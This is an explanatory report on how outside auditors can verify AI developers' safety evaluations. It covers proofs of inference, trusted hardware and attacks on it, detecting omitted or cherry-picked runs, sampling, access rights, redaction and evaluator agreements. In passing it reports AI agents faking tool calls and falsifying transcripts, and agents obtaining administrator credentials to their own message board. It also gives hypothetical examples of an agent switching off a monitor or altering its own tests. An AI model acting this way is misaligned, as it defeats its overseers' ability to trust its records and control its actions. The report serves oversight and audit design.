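Producing a proof takes much longer than checking it. According to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the zkLLM system took 388 seconds to prove a run of Llama 2 7B. The proof was 183 kilobytes and took 2.4 seconds to verify. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports a proving time of 526 seconds for GPT-2 Large on ordinary processors, with only 16 tokens of text.

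Newer systems are much faster. The table converts the rates in *Sable* (2026) and *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) into the time needed for the same 3 million tokens.

| System and model | Time per token | 500 runs of 6,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| zkPyTorch, Llama 3 8B | 150 seconds | 14 years |
| zkLLM, Llama 2 13B | 0.39 seconds | 14 days |
| Sable, Qwen2.5 32B | 0.015 to 0.024 seconds | 13 to 20 hours |

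These systems ran on different hardware. Proving time per token also rises with the length of the text, so long transcripts would take more time than the table suggests. Sable's proofs don't yet hide the weights. Another system, FlashProve, does include zero knowledge. *Sable* reports that FlashProve proved a much larger model, which uses only some of its weights for each token, at 0.56 trillionths of a second per active weight per token. If that rate held for a model with 100 billion active weights, the 3 million tokens would take about two days on one GPU.

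Bicakci wrote in April 2026 that proofs for models with tens of billions of parameters were still computationally prohibitive. By November that was no longer true for short texts, though nobody has yet shown a full audit of a production model. The largest dense model in these comparisons is the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 in *Seal, Then Sample*, which proves only a sample of the layers and reports a single run. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) still describes commercial proof systems as early-stage infrastructure.

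An auditor should check what a proof covers. zkLLM approximates some of the model's functions, so the model in the proof may differ slightly from the one customers use, whereas Sable reproduces every rounding step. A proof that covers only the model's scores for each token would also have the same weakness against invented text as TOPLOC. The proof therefore has to include the choice of each token, preferably with a random seed from the auditor.

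Zero-knowledge proofs also protect only one of the two secrets, because the developer has to see the test questions to run the model and compute the proof. Fully homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted data, could in principle hide the questions as well, but Bicakci considers it several orders of magnitude too slow for language models. For now, an auditor who wants to keep the questions secret therefore needs a TEE, or has to write new questions for each audit.

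### Trusting the chip maker

Anyone who obtains a manufacturer's signing keys could forge an attestation for a test that never ran. Bicakci thinks a national government with detailed knowledge of a chip might also be able to forge one. The lowest layers of a TEE's software are closed source, so outsiders can't rebuild them and compare the hashes.

Trask and colleagues reply that this closed software is the same for every user of the chip, so an operator can't alter it to target one auditor. A manufacturer that helped one customer cheat would also risk its reputation and perhaps its business. This argument seems convincing for an ordinary commercial audit, but it is weaker when the manufacturer, the cloud company and the developer have close ties or are the same firm. Amazon, for example, supplies both the hardware and the cloud for Nitro Enclaves.

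Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on TEEs from several manufacturers, which makes a forged result less likely but a leak more likely. If each of two TEEs independently had a 2% chance of being broken, an attacker could forge matching results from both only 0.04% of the time. But both TEEs would hold the weights and questions, so the chance of a leak from at least one would be almost 4%. An auditor who cares most about the score might accept that, but the developer might not.

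### Physical attacks and ordinary bugs

A TEE is hardest to protect from somebody who can open the machine. Schnabl and colleagues cite BadRAM, an attack that De Meulemeester and others published in May 2025. It makes two addresses refer to the same location in memory, which can let an attacker bypass the TEE's protection.

This matters more in an audit than in most uses of TEEs. A cloud company that rents a TEE to a hospital has little reason to attack it, but a developer under audit may have a strong reason to do so and may keep the machine in its own building. The auditor could insist on hardware in a third party's data centre, with a record of who entered the room, similar to the custody procedures used for physical samples.

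Manufacturers can fix many such flaws with new firmware. Because the attestation includes the firmware's version, auditors can refuse results from vulnerable versions. But if researchers publish an attack in June that also works on April's firmware, an April attestation that the auditor has already accepted becomes weaker evidence, and the auditor may have to repeat the test.

Ordinary software bugs may be the more common problem. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes a review of the TEEs in which Meta processes WhatsApp messages for AI features. The security company found 28 issues, including eight serious ones that might have let attackers bypass the privacy protections. Meta is a large company that had paid attention to security and invited a review, so an auditor should not assume that a developer's first TEE will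 be any better.

### False inputs and outside tools

Attestation covers what the TEE loaded and computed. If a false document enters, the chip will sign the result of processing a false document.

Agents make this harder because most of what they read arrives during the run. If the server in transcript 217 is outside the TEE, its operator could send back "monitor running" when the monitor was off, and the attested transcript would accurately record that false reply.

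Moving the server inside the TEE stops the operator from doing this but doesn't stop the agent. A TEE protects a program from the machine around it, and the agent is part of the program. If OpenAI's agents had falsified their tool results inside a TEE, the false transcripts would have carried valid signatures. The agent's tools therefore need a separate sandbox within the TEE, with a recorder that the agent can't reach.

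Trask and colleagues speculate that if a model tried to change its own test software or weights, the TEE's hash would no longer match and the run would stop immediately. This looks optimistic because they also say the hashes describe each layer as it loads. Stopping a run in progress would require software that keeps measuring after loading.

Some tools can't run inside the TEE. An agent that searches the web must send requests out, and each request may reveal part of a secret test question. The auditor could give the agent a stored copy of the relevant pages, which keeps the questions private but makes the test less realistic. For tools on other machines, each machine could have its own TEE and sign its replies, though Bicakci lists linking attestations across several stages as an unsolved problem. Until it is solved, an attested transcript should mark every entry that came from outside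 the TEE, so that the auditor knows which parts still need a second record.

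## Finding out what was left out

For about two years, academics studied misinformation using Facebook data that left out roughly half of the company's US users. The data, which Facebook supplied through the research consortium Social Science One, included counts of views, clicks, shares and reactions for every web address that users had publicly shared at least 100 times since January 2017. On 10 September 2021, Facebook admitted that the US figures excluded everybody with no detectable political leaning. According to The New York Times' *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (2021), the people included had engaged with political pages enough to make their leanings clear.

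A hash of this dataset would have matched, and a witness could have confirmed that nobody had altered it since its release. Fabio Giglietto, an Italian social media researcher, found the error by comparing the dataset with a report on popular posts that Facebook had published that August. Facebook blamed a technical error and apologised by email and on a call with 47 people, according to ETCentric's *Facebook Apologizes for Providing Researchers Flawed Data* (2021).

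Researchers then had to reassess their published results. Bailey, Gregersen and Roesner added a note to *Interactions with Potential Mis/Disinformation URLs Among U.S. Users on Facebook, 2017-2019* explaining that their findings described only half of US users. Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) repeated their analysis with corrected data in an addendum to *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data*. Their estimate of the share of clicks that went to fake news in December 2018 fell from 10% to 7%. The omission had made Facebook look worse, which suggests it was accidental.

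The dataset's 100-share threshold had distorted the result even more. It inflated the percentage of clicks that went to fake news because people who see a fake news link are more likely to share it publicly. In a representative panel from the research company Nielsen, fake news made up only 2.5% of clicks. Because Facebook had disclosed the threshold, the researchers could apply it to the Nielsen panel, which raised the figure to 7%. Facebook's faulty data still gave 10%. The gap between 7% and 10% was a sign of the missing users, but the researchers had no way to know that, and other differences between the datasets could have explained it.

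### The best of ten evaluations

Suppose a model behaves dangerously in 1% of runs. Its developer carries out a 500-run evaluation ten times and sends the auditor only the one with the fewest dangerous runs. A single evaluation has a 12% chance of showing two or fewer dangerous runs, but the best of ten has a 73% chance. Every transcript could be genuine, signed and tied to the right model, and the auditor would still underestimate the danger. With all ten evaluations, the auditor would have seen about 50 dangerous runs in 5,000 and had a good estimate of the true rate.

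The developer's staff might leave out results without thinking of it as cheating. For example, an engineer may look for faults in a test only after a bad score, then find one and discard the evaluation.

A developer can also choose which system the auditor sees. Brundage and colleagues call the resulting mistake "portfolio blindness". Large developers have many checkpoints, internal research models, preview versions for partners and versions customised for particular clients. An audit could correctly find that the main product is well controlled but miss a riskier model that only the developer's own staff use.

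Accurate figures can also mislead because of what they measure. The Markup's *How We Investigated Facebook's Most Popular Content* (2021) checked Facebook's published rankings against the news feeds of a panel of users. When it counted how many people had seen a link to each website, as Facebook did, it got a similar top 20. But when it counted how often the links appeared, many sensationalist sites ranked above mainstream news. An AI developer could make a similar choice by reporting how many runs contained a dangerous action instead of how many dangerous actions the model took.

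### What a record covers

Ghanem and Al-Bander treat coverage and integrity as separate questions. They cite web-page measurements by Joel Hillier of the verification company Certisyn, who applied their grading system to his own firm's records. Certisyn had read 3,413 public web addresses a total of 4,734 times. It had to set aside 82 addresses (2.4%) because its program might have read only part of the page.

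Besides the 74 files that stopped exactly at the program's reading limit, these included eight compressed files that the program had cut off at the limit and that then expanded beyond it. Someone who looked only for files of exactly the maximum size would have missed those eight. Attested hardware would have signed all 82 incomplete pages as readily as complete ones. (The 2.4% describes one company's web pages and says little about how often AI logs are incomplete.)

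Hillier proposed a rule, which Ghanem and Al-Bander adopted, that every record an audit relies on should state its scope by answering three questions. For the folder of 500 transcripts, the answers might be:

| Question | Developer's answer |
|---|---|
| Did the observation finish? | 494 runs finished and 6 reached the time limit |
| What population did the records come from? | All 540 runs of the server repair test on the 2 April checkpoint, from 10 to 20 April |
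| What did the developer exclude, and why? | 31 runs that lost their connection and 9 that used the wrong system prompt |

If the developer has not declared a record's scope, the auditor may use the record only for conclusions about what it contains. The audit report also gives the share of important records whose scope the developer declared. Ghanem and Al-Bander keep this separate from their evidence grades because a record's completeness does not determine how hard it is to forge.

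The developer can lie in its answers, but the answers give the auditor specific claims to check. For example, the auditor can ask for the error messages from the 31 lost connections, or look up which system prompt the other nine runs used. A similar statement might have exposed Facebook's mistake. The company had about 220 million US users, so anyone who had to state how many of them the dataset covered would have had a good chance of noticing that half were missing.

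### Numbering and registering runs

Shops number their receipts so that the owner can see when one is missing. Similarly, evaluation software can request the next number from a counter as each run starts and write it into the transcript. Every number must then match a transcript, a crash report or a cancelled run. If the auditor receives 500 transcripts numbered between 1 and 540, the developer has to account for the other 40.

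The software must number each run before anyone knows its result. Otherwise the developer could discard 40 bad runs and number the rest from 1 to 500. The auditor or a witness should also control the counter, because a developer that controls it could reset it or keep a second one privately. If that isn't practical, the developer could lodge the latest number with a witness every hour, together with its commitment to the records. This also exposes a developer that drops runs from the end of the series, such as 501 to 540, which would leave no gap in the numbering.

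Numbering alone doesn't stop the developer from choosing the best of ten evaluations, because the developer could number all ten and describe nine as practice. To prevent this, the developer can register its plan with the auditor in advance, as medical researchers do with clinical trials. The plan should name the test, the system's manifest, the number of runs, the scoring method and the faults that would justify excluding a run. Fixing the number of runs prevents the developer from stopping early, say after 300, because the count looks good.

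A dishonest developer could still run the evaluation in secret before registering it, and use those runs to find a system prompt that makes the model behave better. The registered result would then be true for that prompt, and the auditor would need to check that customers' requests use it too. The secret runs wouldn't improve the odds with any given prompt, because the registered evaluation consists of new runs. A model that behaves dangerously 1% of the time would still have only a 12% chance of doing so in two or fewer of them.

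Engineers have to debug their tests, and they would probably ignore a rule that made them register every trial run. A workable compromise might be to let them run tests without registering them, as long as every run gets a number. Only registered evaluations could then support a claim that the model is safe, but a dangerous action in any run could count against that claim.

### Comparing the list with other records

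To find runs that never received a number, the auditor needs records made for another purpose. Every run uses processors, and somebody usually pays for them. Brundage and colleagues recommend compute accounting, the systematic tracking of a company's computing power to check that it was used as the company described. They consider this technically difficult and expect auditors at the lower assurance levels to take most claims about computing on trust. A discrepancy in the accounts may mean that the company is hiding something or that it doesn't know what its machines are doing.

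Compute accounting is better at finding hidden training runs than hidden evaluations. Suppose each 500-run evaluation takes four hours on one GPU. The nine that the developer concealed would take 36 GPU-hours, or 0.0005% of the 7.2 million GPU-hours available in a 30-day month to a company with 10,000 GPUs. Even if the model needed a hundred times as much computing power, the concealed evaluations would take only 0.05%, which would be too little to distinguish from ordinary accounting errors.

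For evaluations, the auditor needs narrower measures of usage, such as the tokens billed to the evaluation team or the number of containers launched for one test. Bills from outside suppliers are especially useful. If another company's model scores the transcripts and that company has charged for 5,000 scorings, the developer must explain why it handed over only 500 transcripts.

The auditor has to start from the bill and look for the matching transcripts. Working from the transcripts to the bill could expose invented runs, but would never reveal an omitted one. Financial auditors face the same problem. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of US public companies, gives an example in *AS 2315*, its standard on sampling. An auditor can ask customers to confirm the debts listed in a company's books, but this can't be relied on to reveal debts that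 the books omit. *AS 1105*, another PCAOB standard, requires auditors who use a company's own information to test whether it is accurate and complete, or test the controls meant to keep it so.

An outside supplier should send its records directly to the auditor. If they pass through the developer, the developer can remove the same runs from the supplier's records and its own. When outside electronic information reaches US financial auditors through the company they audit, PCAOB (2025) requires them to find out where it came from and how the company received, stored and processed it. This applies to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025.

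Even an incomplete outside list can help the auditor estimate how many runs are missing. Suppose the developer lists 500 runs, and the hosting company still has records of 200 runs from a few days that the auditor picked at random. If 180 of those 200 also appear on the developer's list, that list seems to cover about 90% of all runs. The total would then be about 556 (500 ÷ 0.9), so about 56 runs would be missing from the list. The Hugging Face investigators used similar reasoning when they tested how many message authors they could find among their transcripts. The estimate will be too low if the same cause removed runs from both lists.

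Brundage and colleagues also suggest comparing a company's public documents with its private ones. If a published safety report describes three tests of hacking ability and an internal plan lists five, the auditor should ask what happened to the other two.

### Asking the people who were there

A developer may have deleted every record of an evaluation, but the engineer who ran it probably remembers it. The auditor can ask several people separately how many times the team ran the test and why they repeated it. If one says twice and another says ten times, the auditor can investigate the discrepancy. The auditor should choose whom to interview. If the developer chooses, as in Apollo's arrangement with OpenAI, the auditor might never get to speak to the people who know about the discarded runs.

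Whistleblowers can reveal omissions that the auditor never thought to ask about. If ten people know about a hidden evaluation and each independently has a 5% chance of reporting it, there is a 40% chance that at least one will. If only two people know, the chance is about 10%. Protected reporting channels and bounties could raise these figures considerably. If each of the ten had a 15% chance of reporting it, there would be an 80% chance that at least one would. These figures are only illustrative, because employees influence each other.

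Interviews and bounties would have done little to reveal that users were missing from Facebook's data if, as seems likely, nobody at the company knew. Comparing records is the better way to find accidental omissions.

Brundage and colleagues say an AAL-2 audit should catch a company that cherry-picks its evaluation results, but they list deliberate selective disclosure about a company's systems and practices among the things an auditor can detect at AAL-4.

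### How many records to read

Auditors often can't read every transcript, so they need to know how many to draw at random. Suppose a fraction f of the records is bad. The chance that one random record is good is 1 − f, and the chance that n of them are all good is (1 − f)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of drawing at least one bad record, this must be no more than 0.05, which gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − f)

rounded up to the next whole number. If 7% of the records are bad, roughly the share with faked tool calls in the Hugging Face transcripts, n = −2.996 / −0.0726 = 41.3, so the auditor needs 42 records.

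| Share of bad records | Records needed for a 95% chance | Records needed for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 42 | 64 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

If a small fraction f of the records is bad, an auditor needs to read about 3/f randomly chosen records to have a 95% chance of finding at least one bad record. An auditor who reads 299 records and finds nothing wrong can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% are bad, but can't say that none are.

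The formula assumes a list much longer than the sample. In a folder of only 500 transcripts, five of them bad, reading 225 is enough for a 95% chance of finding at least one bad transcript, because each good one the auditor sets aside makes the next more likely to be bad. Random sampling is a poor way to look for a single doctored transcript, because if only one of the 500 is bad, the auditor has to read 475 for the same chance of finding it.

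The calculation is valid only if the auditor can recognise a bad record on reading it. Recognising only half of them halves the effective fraction, so detecting a problem in 1% of records requires a sample of 598 instead of 299. If the auditor recognises one in ten, the required sample is 2,995. No sample is large enough to detect a forgery that leaves no sign in the transcript. The PCAOB's sampling standard likewise warns that an auditor may examine every item and still miss a misstatement.

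False alarms matter too, particularly when an AI model does the reading. A reader that flags every transcript will catch all the bad ones but be useless, so Ghanem and Al-Bander want audit reports to give the false alarm rate alongside the detection rate. They cite a test in which Certisyn's instrument raised no false alarms on 60 clean cases. By the same formula, an instrument with a false alarm rate of nearly 5% would still achieve that result about one time in twenty. At that rate, a sample of 2,995 transcripts could produce about 150 false alarms, while a problem affecting 0.1% of transcripts would contribute about three bad ones.

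The auditor must also draw from a complete list that the developer did not choose. If the developer has removed all 40 bad runs from a set of 540, the auditor can read all 500 remaining runs and find nothing. But if the auditor draws from the 540 run numbers and asks for each transcript, the developer won't be able to supply one for any missing run that is drawn. The missing runs make up 7.4% of the list, so 39 draws give a 95% chance of including at least one. The developer should commit to the full set before the auditor draws.

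### When the developer refuses

A developer that knows which records are damaging may decline to provide them. Brundage and colleagues want a fair process for settling disputes over access. They also want auditors to draw adverse conclusions from an unjustified refusal, and they cite two financial auditing standards as precedents for this, but neither standard tells the auditor to assume the worst.

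Under the international standard, *ISA 705 (Revised), Modifications to the Opinion in the Independent Auditor's Report*, an auditor whose access the managers have restricted must first ask them to lift the restriction. If they refuse, the auditor normally raises the matter with the company's board and looks for another way to get the evidence. If that fails too, the outcome depends on how much the missing evidence could matter:

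| What the auditor knows | Possible effect is limited | Possible effect is widespread |
|---|---|---|
| The accounts are wrong | Qualified opinion, which approves the accounts with a stated exception | Adverse opinion, which says that the accounts are not fairly presented |
| There is too little evidence to tell | Qualified opinion | Withdrawal from the audit or, if that isn't possible, a disclaimer, which gives no opinion |

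An auditor needs evidence that something is wrong to issue an adverse opinion. If a company refuses access to records, the auditor can at most withdraw or disclaim an opinion, but this can still harm the company. An auditor that disclaims an opinion may not say that it audited the accounts, only that the company engaged it to do so. The same rule in AI audits would stop a developer from refusing access to most of its records and then advertising that an outside body had audited its model.

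The American standard, PCAOB's *AS 3105*, similarly states that auditors should ordinarily disclaim an opinion when the client imposes restrictions that significantly limit the audit. It also forbids auditors from approving the accounts with the vague wording "except for" the limits on their work. They must instead describe the possible effects on the accounts. An AI auditor who could not see 40 runs should therefore write "except for any dangerous behaviour in the 40 runs we did not examine", so that readers know what risk remains.

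An innocent explanation for missing records doesn't replace the evidence they contained. When a matter's outcome is uncertain, *AS 3105* allows auditors to qualify or withhold their opinion if relevant evidence existed but the company's retention policy made it unavailable. By the same logic, if an AI developer deletes its logs after 30 days, the auditor should not draw conclusions that depend on those logs, even if the developer acted in good faith.

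A refusal is stronger evidence of wrongdoing when honest developers rarely refuse. Suppose one developer in ten is concealing something serious, and 60% of those refuse a certain request. If 20% of honest developers also refuse, perhaps to protect trade secrets, there is a 25% chance that a developer that refuses is concealing something serious. Suppose the auditor then offers to read the records in a secure room on the developer's premises, and only 2% of honest developers still refuse. If the developers concealing something refuse as often as before, the chance rises to 77%.

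## Access controls, redaction and handover

When an auditor reads confidential records in a secure room on the developer's premises, the developer usually owns the computers. In November 2024, experts working for The New York Times and other newspapers lost about a week's work on such a computer. The newspapers were suing OpenAI for copying their articles, and OpenAI had set up two virtual machines on which the experts could search its training data. In a letter to the court on 20 November, the newspapers' lawyers reported more than 150 hours of searching since the start of the month and said that OpenAI engineers had erased all the programs and search results on one of the machines on 14 November.

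OpenAI recovered much of the data, but not the folder structure or the original file names. The lawyers said that without these, the experts could not use the results to show where the newspapers' articles had gone into OpenAI's models. They said they had no reason to believe the deletion was intentional. OpenAI replied that a change the newspapers had requested to the machine's settings had removed the folders and some file names from a disk meant for temporary storage. It saw no reason to think any files were lost.

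On either account, OpenAI's staff could alter a disk that held evidence against OpenAI. If the inspection rules had let the experts copy their results to their own computer every evening, the accident would have destroyed at most a day of their work.

### Who may change or delete a record

A record store should grant four rights separately:

| Right | Who should hold it | What could go wrong otherwise |
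|---|---|---|
| Create | The evaluation software, through its own account | An engineer types in a run that never happened |
| Read | The auditor and named staff | Test questions or dangerous instructions leak |
| Change | Nobody; a correction is a new entry that refers to the old one | 12 dangerous runs become 2 |
| Delete | A custodian outside the developer, on an agreed schedule | The 40 worst runs disappear |

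An engineer whose evaluation is under review should never be able to change or delete its records. Most engineers wouldn't abuse this access, but anyone who has it will find it hard to prove that they didn't use it. Another department can keep the records if the audit covers a single team, but an outsider has to keep them if it covers the whole company, because every department answers to the same managers.

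Write-once storage uses software to prevent files from being changed or deleted. Amazon's cloud storage, for example, has a setting called Object Lock. In its stricter mode, nobody, including the account owner, can overwrite or delete a locked file before its retention date, or move that date earlier. A looser mode lets selected administrators override the lock, so the auditor needs to ask which mode the developer chose.

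Even the stricter mode leaves some ways to lose a record. The lock protects one version of a file, so an engineer can save a doctored version under the same name, and readers will get that one unless they ask for an earlier version. If the developer encrypted the files with its own key, it can make them unreadable by destroying the key. Amazon also deletes locked files if the customer closes the account. Keeping a copy in an account the auditor controls avoids these problems.

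Different people should administer the evaluation machines and the record store, so that one stolen password doesn't give access to both. This separation also matters for AI agents, since OpenAI's agents obtained administrator credentials in July for the repository that held their own message board. An evaluation program needs permission to add records but not to delete them.

The store should also log each time someone opens a record, and send this log to a system that the store's administrators can't edit. If transcript 217 leaks, investigators can then check who opened it. But if the developer can see that the auditor has opened the same transcript forty times, it can tell what the audit is focusing on. To prevent this, an outside custodian could keep the log of the auditor's access and release it only if there is a dispute.

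### Suspending routine deletion

Many companies delete logs automatically after a fixed period, to save money or protect privacy. A retention hold is an instruction to suspend that deletion for anything an investigation might need. The hold should start as soon as someone discovers an incident, because the auditor may not arrive for weeks and may not know at first what to ask for.

In the Hugging Face case, the attack peaked on 11 July 2026, and the investigators received the larger set of transcripts when they visited on 15 August. If OpenAI had a rule of deleting transcripts after 30 days and had not suspended it, it would have deleted the 11 July transcripts on 10 August.

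A hold needs to cover more than transcripts. For transcript 217, it should list the checkpoint, the document store, the gateway's log of requests and the team's messages about the result.

Broad holds reduce users' privacy. In May 2025, the court in the newspapers' case ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT output it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations users had asked it to delete. OpenAI objected that this conflicted with its promises to users, and the obligation ended in September. Audits of safety tests mostly avoid this conflict because the test runs contain no customer conversations.

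### A receipt for the folder

At handover, the developer and the auditor should sign a receipt. For the 500 transcripts from April, it might read:

| Entry | Delivery 1 |
|---|---|
| Contents | 500 transcripts, one table of scores, one manifest |
| Selection rule | All runs of the server repair test from 10 to 20 April, except 40 listed runs |
| Hashes | One per file, plus the Merkle root of the whole folder |
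| Exported by | A named engineer, 21 June, 14:05 UTC |
| Checked by | A named auditor, 21 June, 14:40 UTC; all hashes match |

The auditor should compute the hashes on their own machine before opening any file, because some programs alter a file when they open it. They should then seal the original folder and work on a copy. If the developer later claims the auditor misquoted a transcript, anybody can compare the quotation with the sealed original.

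Every later delivery needs its own receipt. On their third visit to OpenAI, Wijk and colleagues received 1,196 transcripts, having already received about 285. The two sets contained about 1,300 distinct transcripts, so about 180 were in both, and the simple search that produced the second set had missed about 100 from the first. With a receipt for each delivery, an auditor could check within seconds that the 180 shared files were identical in both.

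If a developer won't let files leave the building, the auditor can still take a copy of the root hash and check the files against it on the next visit.

### What each side can see

Developers give auditors access in roughly four ways, and each exposes the two sides differently:

| Access | What the auditor can verify | What the auditor could leak | What the developer can observe |
|---|---|---|---|
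| Remote interface | How the system answers the auditor's own questions, though not which model is answering | The answers, and the existence of an unreleased model | Every question and when it arrived |
| Developer-issued laptop | Internal documents, dashboards and logs, as the company's systems display them | Anything the auditor can photograph or remember | Potentially every file opened and every key pressed |
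| Work on the premises | Raw records, with staff on hand to explain them | Notes, memories and overheard conversations | All of the above, and whom the auditor meets |
| Secure enclave | That approved code ran on the committed weights | Only the approved outputs, if the software has no holes | The size and timing of the job |

Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it answered a questionnaire from METR and gave METR remote access to the final checkpoint, a version without the usual safeguards, and the raw chain of thought. METR (2026) discloses that it worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its published summary. An auditor with remote access can therefore be free to choose its tests and still need the developer's approval for what it publishes.

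Auditors on the premises can ask for more data when they find a gap, as Wijk and colleagues did, but they also depend on the developer for their tools. OpenAI's filters against hacking initially interfered with the investigators' analysis, and OpenAI had to switch them off. OpenAI also limited how much text they could process, to 40 million tokens a minute at first and 400 million on the last visit. If the 1,300 transcripts averaged 2 million tokens, twelve searches of the full set would take 13 hours at the first limit and 78 minutes at the last. The limit therefore determines how many questions auditors can ask in six days.

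To measure how much deeper access helps, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks to act as auditors. They varied how far into a model the auditor could see, how many questions it could ask and how large it was. In one task, a dishonest developer sometimes replied to a question with the model's answer to a different one. Across 1,500 small classifiers, seeing the model's internals was decisive for catching this, and the layers nearest the input helped most. When the task was to estimate how differently a model treated two groups of people, extra questions and computing power mattered more.

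A developer that refuses to open its model could therefore offer extra queries instead, but these are a poor substitute if the auditor suspects that the answers are falsified. The classifiers were tiny compared with a language model. A developer willing to falsify answers might also falsify the internal numbers.

### Keeping the developer from watching the tests

A developer that reads an auditor's questions can train its next model on them or add a filter that blocks those questions and little else. It can also work out what the auditor suspects and prepare its explanations. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) describes the need to protect both the auditor's tests and the developer's model as the mutual privacy problem.

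An enclave gives the strongest protection against the developer reading an auditor's queries. With ordinary remote access, the contract can forbid the developer's staff to read the auditor's traffic and require the developer to give the auditor a log of anyone who does. Because the developer could alter that log, auditors should save their most revealing questions for the end and ask them only once. They should also analyse the results outside the developer's systems. Wijk and colleagues used OpenAI's model to search OpenAI's transcripts, so OpenAI could in principle have read their queries as they worked, though nothing in their report suggests that it did.

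Reuters reported in October 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI feared that evaluators working inside their offices might carry secrets to rivals. Measures under discussion included having company employees observe evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. The fear is reasonable because the same few organisations evaluate most of the large developers. Goyal and colleagues cite research in which people with only remote access to a model extracted training data or trained imitations of the model.

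An employee who sits beside the auditor hears every question, and other employees are unlikely to speak freely in front of a colleague who reports to management. Inspecting what the auditor takes out of the building would protect most secrets with less harm to the audit. Barring evaluators from working at two companies would make audits harder to staff, because the field has so few experienced people. Using separate teams within one organisation might protect secrets about as well.

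### The auditor's own custody

An auditor that holds several developers' secrets is an attractive target for thieves. METR (2026) describes how it protects such material. It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and gives each unreleased model a codename, such as "playful-panda". Staff use the codename even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is. Only researchers working on a model's evaluation can see its transcripts. New employees practise deflecting awkward questions in mock interviews, and METR keeps a log of slips and near misses.

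Some of the risks on its list are easy to overlook. The screen outside a meeting room may show the meeting's title. An employee who bets on a public forecasting site may reveal what they know. An employee who truthfully says that METR does not have access to a certain model narrows down which models it does have access to.

These precautions also limit what the public hears. METR tells its staff to support any comment on a developer with public information alone. An evaluator who has seen something worrying in a confidential transcript can't hint at it in an interview, so their silence doesn't show that they found nothing wrong.

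In March 2026, attackers stole a METR key for using publicly available models. Over three weeks, they used about $600,000 in credits, which the models' developer had supplied free, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits*. A spending limit should have caught use of nearly $29,000 a day much sooner. In May, attackers probed METR's public systems. METR (2026) believes that neither incident exposed sensitive information. The key's narrow scope probably helped, because stealing a key that also opened unreleased models would have been far more serious.

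### Checking a redacted transcript

Auditors and developers often have to hide part of a record before sharing it. If the developer built a Merkle tree from the record's parts and gave the root to a witness, readers can still check the remaining parts against that root.

If message 6 of eight messages from transcript 217 contains a working password, the developer can publish the other seven with their salts and only the hash h6 in place of message 6. A reader hashes the seven messages, puts h6 in the gap and computes the root. If the result matches the root from April, the seven messages are unchanged and exactly one is missing, between 5 and 7. To hide messages 5 to 8, the developer could publish the single hash h5-8 in their place.

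The developer must keep the salt for message 6 secret, so that nobody can guess the password from h6. Hiding the password means hiding the whole part that contains it, so the developer can hide less if each part is a sentence rather than a message. But the software has to divide the text into parts before it computes the root, when nobody yet knows what will need hiding.

The tree can't show whether the developer had a good reason for the redaction, because the hashes would match whatever message 6 contained. It might have held a password or the sentence "The rules forbid switching off the monitor, but nobody will notice". With that message hidden, messages 5 and 7 would show a slow server and then a stopped monitor, which looks like an accident.

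Someone independent has to read the redacted material. When Anthropic published a report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work, METR (2026) read the unredacted version and discussed the redactions in its own public review. This gives readers who trust METR some protection against redactions that remove the worst evidence.

### Thirty quotations

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report by Wijk and colleagues except the general scope and terms of their work. The private version they gave OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI, citing intellectual property, limited the public version to 30, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others in curly brackets. Where they weren't sure what part of a passage meant, they added angle brackets.

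OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model, some figures about the transcripts, and part of one agent's name. An outsider cannot easily see what a rival could learn from a name. The reasoning text, however, might reveal how OpenAI trains its models, although thirty passages would also reveal some of that.

The limit has little effect on the report's figures. The finding that agents faked tool calls in at least 96 transcripts doesn't depend on how many of them the report quotes. But readers have to trust the investigators' wording of the paraphrased passages, and a Merkle tree can't help them check it because a paraphrase has a different hash from the original. The investigators could have printed a salted hash of each original passage beside its paraphrase. A court or later auditor who obtained the original could then confirm the match and judge whether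 the paraphrase was fair.

The report opens with a redaction summary statement, which says that OpenAI removed nothing important to the investigators' conclusions apart from the redactions the report mentions. This is clever because it informs readers about the redactions without revealing what they hide. If OpenAI had insisted on cutting an important finding and the two sides could not agree on how to describe the cut, the investigators could have changed the statement, and readers would have noticed.

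The statement is only as reliable as the investigators' judgment of what was important, and their concern about future invitations may have influenced that judgment. It also covers only what they saw, so a transcript that OpenAI never handed over would not count as a redaction.

In other reports, the company decides earlier what can be published. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR wrote a private report for each participating company, and the company approved which non-public information METR could use in the public one. METR also spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's monitoring of its agents. It published the results in October and said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings.

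Developers could often hide less. Anthropic had a Claude model review part of its own risk report and published the criticisms. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the model objected that Anthropic had redacted an entire incident that was among the most informative about the model's alignment, when it could have published an abstract description. Anthropic called the criticisms fair. (A developer's own model is hardly an independent reviewer, but here its criticism went against the developer.)

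### The agreements of late 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman of OpenAI promised them "employee-like access". Sources told Reuters that both companies were still seeking strict control over publication as of 5 October. Anthropic replied that this account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports.

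Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* sets out the terms Anthropic announced on 15 October. thezvi quotes the November announcements by OpenAI and Apollo Research.

| Developer and evaluator | Work | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Risks, incidents and company practices | Six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic can't veto findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public |
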